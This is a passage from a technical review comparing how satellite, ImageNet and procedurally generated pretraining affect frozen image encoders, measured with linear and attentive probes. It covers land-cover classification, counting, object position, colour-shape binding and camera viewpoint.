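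Lahrichi, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?*, because they pretrained both encoders in each pair themselves. They collected GeoNet, a set of about a million colour images from Sentinel-2, which also supplied EuroSAT's images. They then trained a masked autoencoder and a SwAV encoder separately on GeoNet and ImageNet, with the same procedure and amount of computation. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on EuroSAT, averaged over five runs.

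| Pretraining | 64 labels | 256 labels | 1,024 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| Masked autoencoder, GeoNet | 76% | 87% | 93% |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 81% | 89% | 94% |
| SwAV, GeoNet | 81% | 87% | 92% |
| ImageNet labels | 78% | 87% | 91% |

GeoNet never did better than generic pretraining. With about 2,000 test images, a difference of a point or two could be chance, but a large benefit from satellite pretraining would have been visible. None appeared, even with 64 labels, where pretraining matters most.

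The autoencoder pretrained on GeoNet learned more about what satellite images look like than the one pretrained on ImageNet. When Lahrichi and colleagues hid parts of EuroSAT images, the GeoNet autoencoder filled them in with an average error of 0.095, compared with 0.112 for the ImageNet one. This advantage didn't help a linear probe tell the land-cover classes apart, apparently because ImageNet features already capture the colours and textures that separate them.

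ImageNet had the advantage of larger photographs, so the networks drew their crops from about four times as many pixels. To check whether GeoNet was a poor collection, Lahrichi and colleagues also pretrained on SSL4EO, an independent set of Sentinel-2 images, and got almost identical results. Pretraining on ImageNet and then GeoNet improved on GeoNet alone by a point or two on most tasks, but not on EuroSAT.

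These results suggest that the pretraining images are not the main cause of the EuroSAT gap. Satellite images can still help, as GeoNet did on other tasks. The results are also compatible with the experiments in which encoders pretrained on matching images always came first, because those experiments compared how encoders ranked, and a matching collection can rank first by a margin too small to matter. For a frozen encoder on EuroSAT, a better ImageNet objective helps more than satellite images. Correct resizing and normalisation, which Corley and colleagues found can add 11 points, may help more than either.

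### Few labels, built structures and image scale

The matched pairs differ most when labels are scarcest. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the linear probes, training on 1% to 50% of each dataset's images. The table shows the satellite encoder's lead at 1% and 50%.

| Satellite encoder | Dataset | 1% of labels | 50% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | RSICD | +8.9 | +0.4 |
| SatDINO | UC Merced | +4.4 | −0.1 |
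| Scale-MAE | RSICD | +15.4 | +2.5 |
| RemoteCLIP | RESISC45 | +4.5 | +1.3 |
| Satellite DINOv3 | RESISC45 | −28.2 | −6.1 |
| Satellite DINOv3 | UC Merced | −46.1 | −8.0 |

For UC Merced, 1% is one labelled image per class. With more labels, a probe can partly make up for a poor representation, for example by learning which values to ignore. The choice of satellite encoder therefore matters most to a team with few labels. Agrawal and colleagues advise testing the candidates on a small labelled sample from the target area, which takes little compute when the encoders are frozen.

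The differences are also concentrated in certain classes. On RESISC45, the satellite DINOv3 lost 34.7 points on basketball courts, 34.4 on palaces and 33.0 on tennis courts, but gained 5.9 on mountains. SatMAE lost 17 to 20 points on palaces, airports and storage tanks. The encoders that outperformed their partners gained on similar classes, such as tennis courts for RemoteCLIP (+13.0) and baseball diamonds for Scale-MAE (+8.5). Thirteen natural classes, including forest, desert and lake, changed by only 0.8 to 3.0 points on average, depending on the pair.

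Agrawal and colleagues describe the affected classes as small man-made objects, though "built structures" may be more accurate, since an airport isn't small. The pattern helps explain why EuroSAT shows such small differences, because the classes on which satellite pretraining matters most can't appear there. A tennis court, for example, covers less than three pixels at EuroSAT's resolution.

Image scale is a plausible reason for the pattern. A court has a fixed size on the ground, so its size in pixels depends on the camera, and an encoder may fail to recognise it at a scale that was rare in its pretraining images. The matched pairs don't test this directly. Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*. They pretrained iBOT, which combines DINO's matching of views with filling in hidden patches, on about two million tiles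 from MillionAID, a collection of overhead images. For one version they resized the crops during pretraining, so that objects appeared at many scales, and for another they didn't. They compared both with the public iBOT, which was pretrained on resized crops from ImageNet.

They trained linear probes on sharp images and tested them on sharp and degraded ones. To degrade an image, they shrank it to an eighth of its width and height and enlarged it again, which imitates a lower-resolution satellite image.

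| Pretraining of iBOT | RESISC45, sharp | RESISC45, degraded | UC Merced, sharp | UC Merced, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, resized crops | 91.7% | 40.2% | 98.0% | 61.4% |
| MillionAID, resized crops | 94.6% | 25.1% | 99.5% | 31.3% |
| MillionAID, crops not resized | 91.0% | 9.3% | 96.9% | 34.0% |

On sharp images, the satellite version with resized crops made about a third fewer errors than the ImageNet version on RESISC45. Without the resizing, it did slightly worse than the ImageNet version on both datasets. Whether satellite pretraining helped therefore depended on one augmentation setting, much as the difference between Scale-MAE and SatMAE depended on the training recipe. After full fine-tuning, the ImageNet and MillionAID versions performed almost equally well on sharp images, so the advantage matters mainly for frozen encoders.

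On the degraded images, ImageNet pretraining led instead, by 15 points on RESISC45 and 30 on UC Merced, perhaps because the MillionAID features depend more on fine detail. Vanyan and colleagues conclude that satellite pretraining brings no consistent improvement at this model size. It did help on sharp images, but relying on those gains would be risky if the camera might change.

Park, Seo and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval*, found a similar weakness when they searched collections for images of the same class as a query. All eight satellite models did much worse when their pretraining images came from a different satellite dataset. For example, SatMAE's score on fMoW's colour images fell from 61.9 to 45.3, while the generic DINOv3 scored 78.6. An encoder pretrained on satellite images can still be out of its domain on a new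 sensor or resolution.

### Patch features and the silhouette score

A poor read-out could have made some of the satellite encoders look worse than they are, so Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the average of each transformer's patch vectors and with an attentive probe. Four of the five pairs kept the same overall winner throughout. Under k-NN, SatMAE went from trailing its ImageNet partner by an average of 0.2 points to leading it by 12.0, mainly because averaging the patches greatly lowered the partner's score. But SatMAE still lost under every trained probe, so the choice of vector isn't its main problem.

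Patch averaging removed only about half of the satellite DINOv3's deficit on UC Merced. Even with the best choice of features for each model, the satellite version trailed the web version by 10.6 points on UC Merced and 6.2 points on RSICD.

Agrawal and colleagues also looked for a quick way to predict which encoder would do well. The silhouette score measures how clearly a representation separates the classes of the new task. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to other images of its own class, and $b_i$ its average distance to the images of the nearest other class. Then

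$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score is the average of $s_i$ over all images. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated classes and near 0 when neighbouring classes overlap. On RESISC45, satellite training raised CLIP's score from 0.13 to 0.23, while the satellite DINOv3 scored 0.03 and the web version 0.17.

Across the 14 encoders, the silhouette score had a rank correlation of at least 0.96 with k-NN accuracy on every dataset except EuroSAT, and a small labelled sample was enough to compute it. The high correlation is not very surprising, because both measures depend on which images lie close together. Anyone with enough labels to compute the score could also run k-NN on the same images.

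On EuroSAT, the correlation was only 0.68. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most encoders already separate its ten broad classes well enough, so the remaining errors have little to do with overall separation. The small gaps between encoders on EuroSAT are consistent with this explanation.

### DINOv3's own satellite tests

A loss of 22.5 points is large enough to raise doubts about how outsiders used the satellite DINOv3, but the developers' own tests in *DINOv3* (2025) also favour the web version on most recognition tasks. Those tests compared two frozen networks with about seven billion parameters each, while Agrawal and colleagues tested smaller networks trained to imitate them. The larger networks received only colour images, except on Open-Canopy, whose images also have an infrared channel. GEO-Bench is a collection of satellite tasks that includes a version of EuroSAT.

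| Task | Web DINOv3 | Satellite DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, accuracy | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| ForestNet (causes of deforestation), accuracy | 57.9% | 62.3% |
| Average of six GEO-Bench classification tasks | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Average of six GEO-Bench segmentation tasks | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| iSAID, outlining objects | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| DIOR, detecting objects | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Open-Canopy, average error in tree height | 2.17 m | 2.02 m |

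The web model scored higher on five of the six classification tasks, all except ForestNet. The satellite model made smaller errors on all five tree-height tests. *DINOv3* attributes this to knowledge of the sensor and of how bright things appear from above, which matters more for measuring height than for naming scenes.

The two models shared most of their settings, but the satellite model trained for about 118,000 steps, while the paper lists a million for DINOv3's main model. Longer training and a larger image collection could explain some of the web model's lead in recognition. The satellite model did better on tree height despite its shorter training and smaller collection, so that result is stronger evidence that pretraining on satellite images helps.

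The satellite DINOv3 also does better in some other surveys. *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a test suite for satellite encoders, ranks it first among models using only colour images on BigEarthNet, So2Sat, EuroSAT and ForestNet. On the GEO-Bench versions of these four datasets, the developers' scores for the web and satellite models tie on average, because the satellite model's large lead on ForestNet offsets its small losses elsewhere. The choice of datasets can therefore make this encoder look excellent or poor. Its worst results come from sharp aerial photographs full of built structures.

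### Extra bands, radar and dense prediction

Comparisons on colour images leave out much of what satellites record, such as near-infrared light, which helps show how healthy plants are, and radar, which works through cloud. A generic encoder has only three input channels. Users can add more by copying the weights of its first layer, but in *geo-eval-harness* this lowered the accuracy of 49 of 53 general vision models, by a median of 2.0 points. OlmoEarth, an encoder built for satellite data, averaged 78.4 on the four datasets with all its bands, against 75.8 for the best colour-only model.

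*GEO-Bench-2* (2025) identifies tasks on which performance drops by a statistically significant amount when the bands beyond colour are removed. Three satellite encoders that accept many bands, TerraMind, Prithvi and Clay, took the top places on these tasks. ConvNeXt networks, including versions pretrained on ImageNet-22k, came surprisingly close. Using only colour instead of all the bands could reduce performance by up to about 10%, so a colour-only encoder is unsuitable for some applications, however good its features are.

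EuroSAT is a less clear case. In *DINOv3*'s tests, the frozen web-pretrained model scored 97.0% using only RGB bands, while the multi-band encoders DOFA and Prithvi scored 96.6% and 96.4% after fine-tuning. DOFA and Prithvi are much smaller, but their extra bands and fine-tuning evidently weren't enough to put them ahead.

Even with more bands, whether pretraining on satellite images helps can depend on the pretraining method. *Landsat-Bench* (Corley, Sharma and Crasto, 2025) rebuilds EuroSAT from Landsat 8 satellite images. These have seven bands, but each pixel covers 30 metres, so a patch is only 22 pixels wide. The MoCo-v2 and SimCLR encoders were both pretrained on the same Landsat collection. The table gives linear-probe accuracy.

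| Architecture | ImageNet | Landsat, MoCo-v2 | Landsat, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.0% | 82.8% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| Small vision transformer | 86.4% | 88.8% | 77.6% |

MoCo-v2 beat ImageNet pretraining by 1.8 to 3.5 points, while SimCLR trailed it by 5.5 to 12.5, although both methods train by matching altered views. The ranking again depends on the read-out, since under k-NN SimCLR's vision transformer was the best of all nine encoders on this dataset, with 83.4%. The ImageNet encoders had to use copied first-layer weights for the extra bands, so MoCo-v2's lead may partly reflect that disadvantage.

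On radar images, whether satellite pretraining helps depends on how closely the pretraining data match the task. In Park and colleagues' image searches on Sentinel-1 radar data, seven of the eight satellite models beat the generic DINOv3 when they had been pretrained on the dataset being searched. SatMAE, for example, scored 70.9 to DINOv3's 62.5. When the satellite models had been pretrained on other datasets, all eight scored below DINOv3, even though radar images look very different from photographs.

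Colour-only satellite pretraining has shown some of its largest benefits in dense prediction, which gives an answer for every pixel. Lahrichi and colleagues tested frozen SwAV encoders on SEN12MS, a land-cover mapping task, with 1,024 labelled images. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.59 after pretraining on GeoNet and 0.49 after ImageNet. On EuroSAT, the same ImageNet encoder had scored two points higher than the GeoNet one. Fine-tuning lowered both scores on SEN12MS to 0.48.

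The best satellite encoder for classification isn't necessarily the best for segmentation. Straka and Gruber found that SatDINO beat Scale-MAE in k-NN classification on all six of their datasets, but Scale-MAE did better on all three of their segmentation datasets at the larger image size. This may be because Scale-MAE is a masked autoencoder, which has to keep local detail to fill in missing patches, and segmentation depends on exactly where things are.

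## Synthetic scenes: counting, distance and position

EuroSAT images look different from ImageNet photographs, but the task is still to assign a category, in this case a type of land cover. Rendered scenes usually differ from ImageNet in both the images and the task. A CLEVR image looks unlike a photograph, and its label is a number or a distance instead of a category. A low score could come from either difference, and each needs a different fix.

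### dSprites and SmallNORB

Two other image sets in VTAB test position and angle. dSprites contains flat white shapes with no texture, colour or depth. Zhai and colleagues divide position and angle into 16 bins each, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. SmallNORB contains grey photographs of toys, such as cars and animals, taken from 9 camera heights and 18 directions. Its two tasks are to predict the height (elevation), where chance is 11.1%, and the direction (azimuth), where chance is 5.6%. In all four tasks, an answer that is one bin off counts as wrong.

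### Pretraining on images made by short programs

Baradad, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning*, pretrained encoders without photographs. They collected 21,083 shaders from Twitter and the website Shadertoy. Shaders are short programs that compute the colour of every pixel. These ones draw animated shapes and textures, so each one produces different images at different points in time.

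One study pretrained a ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 for 200 epochs on each of several image sources, including ImageNet and Places, using 1.3 million images from each. It then fitted linear probes to the frozen encoders on all the VTAB tasks, with up to 10,000 labelled images per task.

The raw program images worked poorly. The network could apparently tell most programs apart by something as simple as the background colour, and use that to match views. Blending six frames from different programs into each image made this shortcut harder to use and raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 30.3% to 44.8%, compared with 55.6% for pretraining on Places.

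The table shows accuracy on individual tasks. The last column is for images from StyleGAN, an image-generating network, with untrained weights.

| Task | Random weights | ImageNet | Places | Programs | Programs, blended | Untrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 7.7% | 71.6% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 47.4% |
| EuroSAT | 49.2% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| CLEVR counting | 24.0% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 47.7% |
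| CLEVR distance | 43.1% | 51.1% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 48.1% | 55.1% |
| dSprites position | 6.6% | 13.5% | 11.7% | 18.7% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| dSprites angle | 7.9% | 12.9% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| SmallNORB elevation | 17.3% | 38.8% | 35.7% | 35.1% | 29.9% | 38.2% |
| SmallNORB azimuth | 9.4% | 27.7% | 24.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 23.5% |

The unblended programs beat ImageNet by about five percentage points on both dSprites tasks. Another simple source, pictures of overlapping random shapes, reached 20.6% accuracy on position. Baradad and colleagues attribute this to the training images' resemblance to dSprites, which also consists of simple generated shapes. Blending removed most of the programs' advantage, perhaps because blended frames no longer contain clean outlines. The best of these encoders still got about four in five answers wrong.

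On EuroSAT, pretraining on ImageNet scored at least two points higher than pretraining on any generated source. It also did best on six of VTAB's seven natural tasks, all except house numbers. Still, abstract patterns did surprisingly well on land cover, where both the blended programs and the untrained generator scored higher than the real photographs of Places.

As with photographs, the variety of images mattered more than their number. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of images, accuracy on ImageNet classes kept rising as the number of programs grew. Drawing 200 times as many images from the same programs raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points, and CLEVR counting accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.6%.

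### Appearance or question

These results help separate the effect of an image's appearance from the effect of the question asked about it. VTAB's KITTI task adds the missing combination, ordinary photographs with distance labels. The next table shows the share of a randomly initialised encoder's errors that ImageNet pretraining removed.

| Images | Label is a category | Label describes layout |
|---|---|---|
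| Photographs | Pets: 69% | KITTI distance: 8% |
| Unlike photographs | EuroSAT: 91% | CLEVR counting: 31%; CLEVR distance: 14% |

ImageNet pretraining helped most on satellite images, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs, and least on KITTI's photographs of roads. The task therefore seems to matter more than how the images look. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, but KITTI did have room for a larger gain. ImageNet pretraining raised accuracy on it to only 49.7%, while a fine-tuned ImageNet network in VTAB reached 75.3%.

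Baradad and colleagues attribute the pattern to the augmentations, which make an encoder insensitive to number, position and size. The results fit this explanation, but every encoder here had the same objective and the same kind of read-out, so the experiment can't show how much of this information the encoders had actually lost.

Other results suggest that networks pretrained on ImageNet keep much of the information about position. In Goyal and colleagues' study, a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet without labels placed 95.7% of the dSprites shapes in the correct position bin, compared with 13.5% here. The networks differ in size and training method, but the read-out probably also contributes to the gap. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so moving a shape sideways mostly shifts the pattern in the feature maps without changing their average over the image. A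 probe on that average can locate the shape only through side effects, such as changes in the features near the image's edges.

### Position in recent encoders

Recent encoders also look weak on these tasks when tested with standard linear probes. In 2026 tests by Lowe and colleagues, their Bootleg encoder scored 40.9% on dSprites position, and the model distilled from DINOv2 scored 34.3% on SmallNORB elevation.

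Encoders of the same generation do much better on other tests. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear regressions to a frozen DINOv3 to predict the coordinates of people and animals in two synthetic worlds. The regressions explained 88% of the variance in position ($R^2 = 0.88$) from the class token alone and 82% from the average of the patch vectors. Averaging worked better for small objects and worse for large ones.

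A score of 41% on dSprites position is compatible with a fairly good estimate of where the shape is, so the two kinds of result conflict less than they seem to. With $R^2 = 0.88$, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.88} \approx 0.35$ standard deviations. If positions are spread evenly over 16 bins, one standard deviation is 4.6 bins, so the typical error is about 1.6 bins. Predictions with normally distributed errors of this size would fall in the correct bin only about a quarter of the time.

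*Sophon* (2026) used linear probes on computer-generated scenes to test whether frozen encoders represent spatial direction, such as left or right. DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (an image-text encoder similar to CLIP) all reached about 85%. They did best in their middle layers, roughly the 11th to the 20th. DINOv2 learned without text, so this ability doesn't depend on training with captions.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

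A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same colours, the same shapes and the same number of objects as one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Telling them apart requires binding, which means representing which features belong to the same object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much of this information a representation contains. Let $O$ be a list of yes-or-no entries that records which of the possible objects are in the scene, and let $Z$ be the representation. The share of binding information in $Z$ is

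$$\beta = \frac{I(O;Z)}{H(O)} = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)},$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the representation and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A value of 1 means that the representation settles which objects are present, and 0 means that it gives no information about them.

Nobody can compute $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a real encoder, so Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the objects from $Z$ and measured their cross-entropy loss. On average, this loss can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, so a low loss shows that $Z$ contains information about the objects. A high loss may only mean that the probe is too weak to extract that information, so they tried linear, quadratic, deeper and attention-based probes.

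In vision transformers, probes recovered less than half of the binding information from the class token. Most of what they recovered was in quadratic form, so a probe has to multiply pairs of values to read it, and a linear probe would miss it. From the full set of patch vectors, a simple attention probe recovered nearly all of the binding information. The encoder's final output therefore contains the information, but most of it doesn't reach the class token in usable form.

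### A read-out that selects regions

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested the effect of pooling more directly by keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the read-out. Each generated image had a white background and one target, a circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these objects shared the target's colour and some its shape, but none shared both. The probe had to classify the target by colour and shape, which gives six classes.

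They also edited each test image by swapping the target's colour or shape with that of another object. The edit changes the correct answer but not the overall mix of colours and shapes. A probe scores only if it gets both versions right, so uniform guessing succeeds 2.8% of the time.

Their foveated read-out is an attentive probe with a single query, trained only on class labels, without the target's location. As an upper limit, they also averaged only the patches that cover the target. The table gives accuracy on the pairs for a frozen SigLIP encoder.

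| Read-out | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's own summary vector | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Average of all patches | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Foveated | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Target's patches only | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Making the probe nonlinear barely changed accuracy, but selecting patches before averaging them raised it from chance to over 90%. CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, showed the same pattern. All the SigLIP read-outs were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone, so the encoder did capture the colours and shapes.

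Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure as dilution. If an edit to the target affects $M$ of the image's $N$ patches and changes their vectors by $\Delta \bar x$ on average, the average over the whole image changes by about

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta \bar x.$$

The target is about 28 pixels wide and SigLIP's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the target touches at most 9 of the 729 patches. Averaging the patches shrinks a change in the target to about 1/81 of its size or less, while changes in the other objects still affect the average. Irrelevant changes to the scene altered the averaged vector 7 to 15 times as much as changes to the target did, depending on how crowded the scene was. They altered the foveated vector about 0.3 times as much.

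Ordinary accuracy hid much of this problem. With 10 to 19 other objects, the nonlinear probe on the averaged vector identified the target correctly in 65.7% of the unedited images, far above chance (16.7%). But its accuracy rose or fell by 15 to 28 percentage points when the number of similar-looking objects changed, which suggests that its predictions depended on the overall mix of colours and shapes. A CLEVR probe that is right half the time could be relying on similar cues.

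Pooling also lowers accuracy on photographs. In another test, each photograph came with two questions about the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the left and right animal. The nonlinear probe answered both questions correctly for 4.3% of pairs when it used the averaged vector and 17.0% when the question guided the selection of patches. Even with the correct region supplied, it reached only 33.0%, partly because the colour labels are unreliable.

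### Counting

A foveated read-out works well for finding one object but not for counting several, because, like any attentive probe, it returns an average. A plain average over the image retains roughly how much of the picture the objects cover, but in CLEVR this area doesn't reliably indicate how many there are, since objects have two sizes and stand at different distances. A read-out that sums the evidence from each patch, without dividing by the number of patches or by the attention weights, would suit counting better.

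*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) provides some evidence that image encoders retain more information about the number of objects than probes on their features recover. The paper covers models that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. Probes on the encoder recovered small numbers of pedestrians or traffic barrels well when the objects were close, but less well when they were far away. Probe accuracy then rose sharply in the middle of the language model. For one model, Ovis2.5, and objects 10 metres away, it increased from 67.6% to 87.8% within four layers, on a scale where chance is zero.

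Like a projector, the language model can only transform the image information it receives from the encoder, so it must have made existing information easier for the probe to use. The improvement was similar at all distances, which suggests that distant objects also scored lower partly because information about them was hard for the probe to use. But this test involved small counts of one kind of object, whereas CLEVR scenes contain mixed objects.

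### Viewpoints outside the probe's training range

A high probe score can also mislead, since the probe may rely on a simple visual cue that happens to work in the training scenes. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested for this with rendered scenes of a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. The camera moved around the spheres, but its angle and zoom kept their centres at the same two pixels, so a linear read-out had to predict the viewing direction from other changes, such as apparent size, shading and shadows.

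The eight frozen models included encoders and image generators. For comparison, a small neural network predicted the direction using only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. Ding fitted every read-out on one set of camera paths, then tested it on new scenes with cameras inside and outside the range of those paths. The table shows the average error for six of the nine models. Random guessing would give an average error of 90°.

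| Source of the prediction | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 2.1° | 6.2° |
| DINOv2 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| SigLIP | 3.0° | 7.5° |
| CLIP | 2.6° | 8.0° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (image generator) | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

The encoders did no better than the simple measurements inside the range. Outside it, the measurements became nearly useless, while seven of the eight encoders stayed within about 8°. Their features evidently contain more general information about direction than those few measurements, although pretraining may have included similar viewpoints.

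The result doesn't hold for every object. For cylinders, and for cubes lined up with the pair, read-outs from DINOv2 and an image generator were accurate inside the range but failed outside it. The visible top of a cylinder changes with the camera's height as well as its direction, and every camera outside the range was at an unfamiliar height for its direction. Read-outs fitted to a single pair of scanned household objects were accurate to within a few degrees inside the range but also failed outside it.

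These read-outs also had an advantage over an ordinary linear probe because they used only the patches at each object's known position, from whichever layer worked best on separate scenes. SmallNORB's low azimuth scores, by contrast, came from a single vector for the whole image, and any prediction outside the correct 20° bin counted as wrong, however close it was. An encoder can therefore contain precise viewpoint information and still score poorly on a test like SmallNORB.

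### Finding the cause of a failure

Pooling causes the binding failure in crowded scenes. The same frozen encoder goes from chance to over 90% accuracy when the read-out selects patches, so pretraining a new encoder would be a waste of effort. Keeping the patch vectors fixes the problem, and it takes more storage but no extra pass through the encoder.

If only a summary vector is available, for instance because the images were deleted, a quadratic or other nonlinear probe is worth trying. The quadratic information in the class token suggests that such a probe should help when a scene contains a few objects. It may not help in heavy clutter, where the nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one.

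Poor performance on CLEVR distance seems to be mainly a problem of reading out information the encoder already has. Using features from all layers, with rough positions preserved, raised a frozen ResNet-50's score by about 20 points, and even widening the final representation helped somewhat. These results suggest trying both intermediate layers and a coarse grid of features before changing the encoder.

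It is less certain whether frozen features contain the information needed for counting. None of the studies of binding or viewpoint tested counting on CLEVR, and a frozen vision transformer still scored 22 points below its fine-tuned version when the read-out used features from every layer. The most informative next test would be a read-out that sums over patches. If it failed with plenty of labels, the information would probably be missing, and only fine-tuning or a different pretraining objective could supply it. Fine-tuning works when labels are plentiful, as it did in VTAB. Pretraining on different-looking images is unlikely to help much, because none of the generated sources improved counting by more than 0.3 points over ImageNet.

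Any read-out that does well should also be tested on scenes outside its training range. For distance, the test could use camera heights absent from the training scenes. For counting, the training scenes could pair high counts mostly with small objects and the test scenes could reverse this, which would expose a read-out that measures covered area instead of the number of objects.
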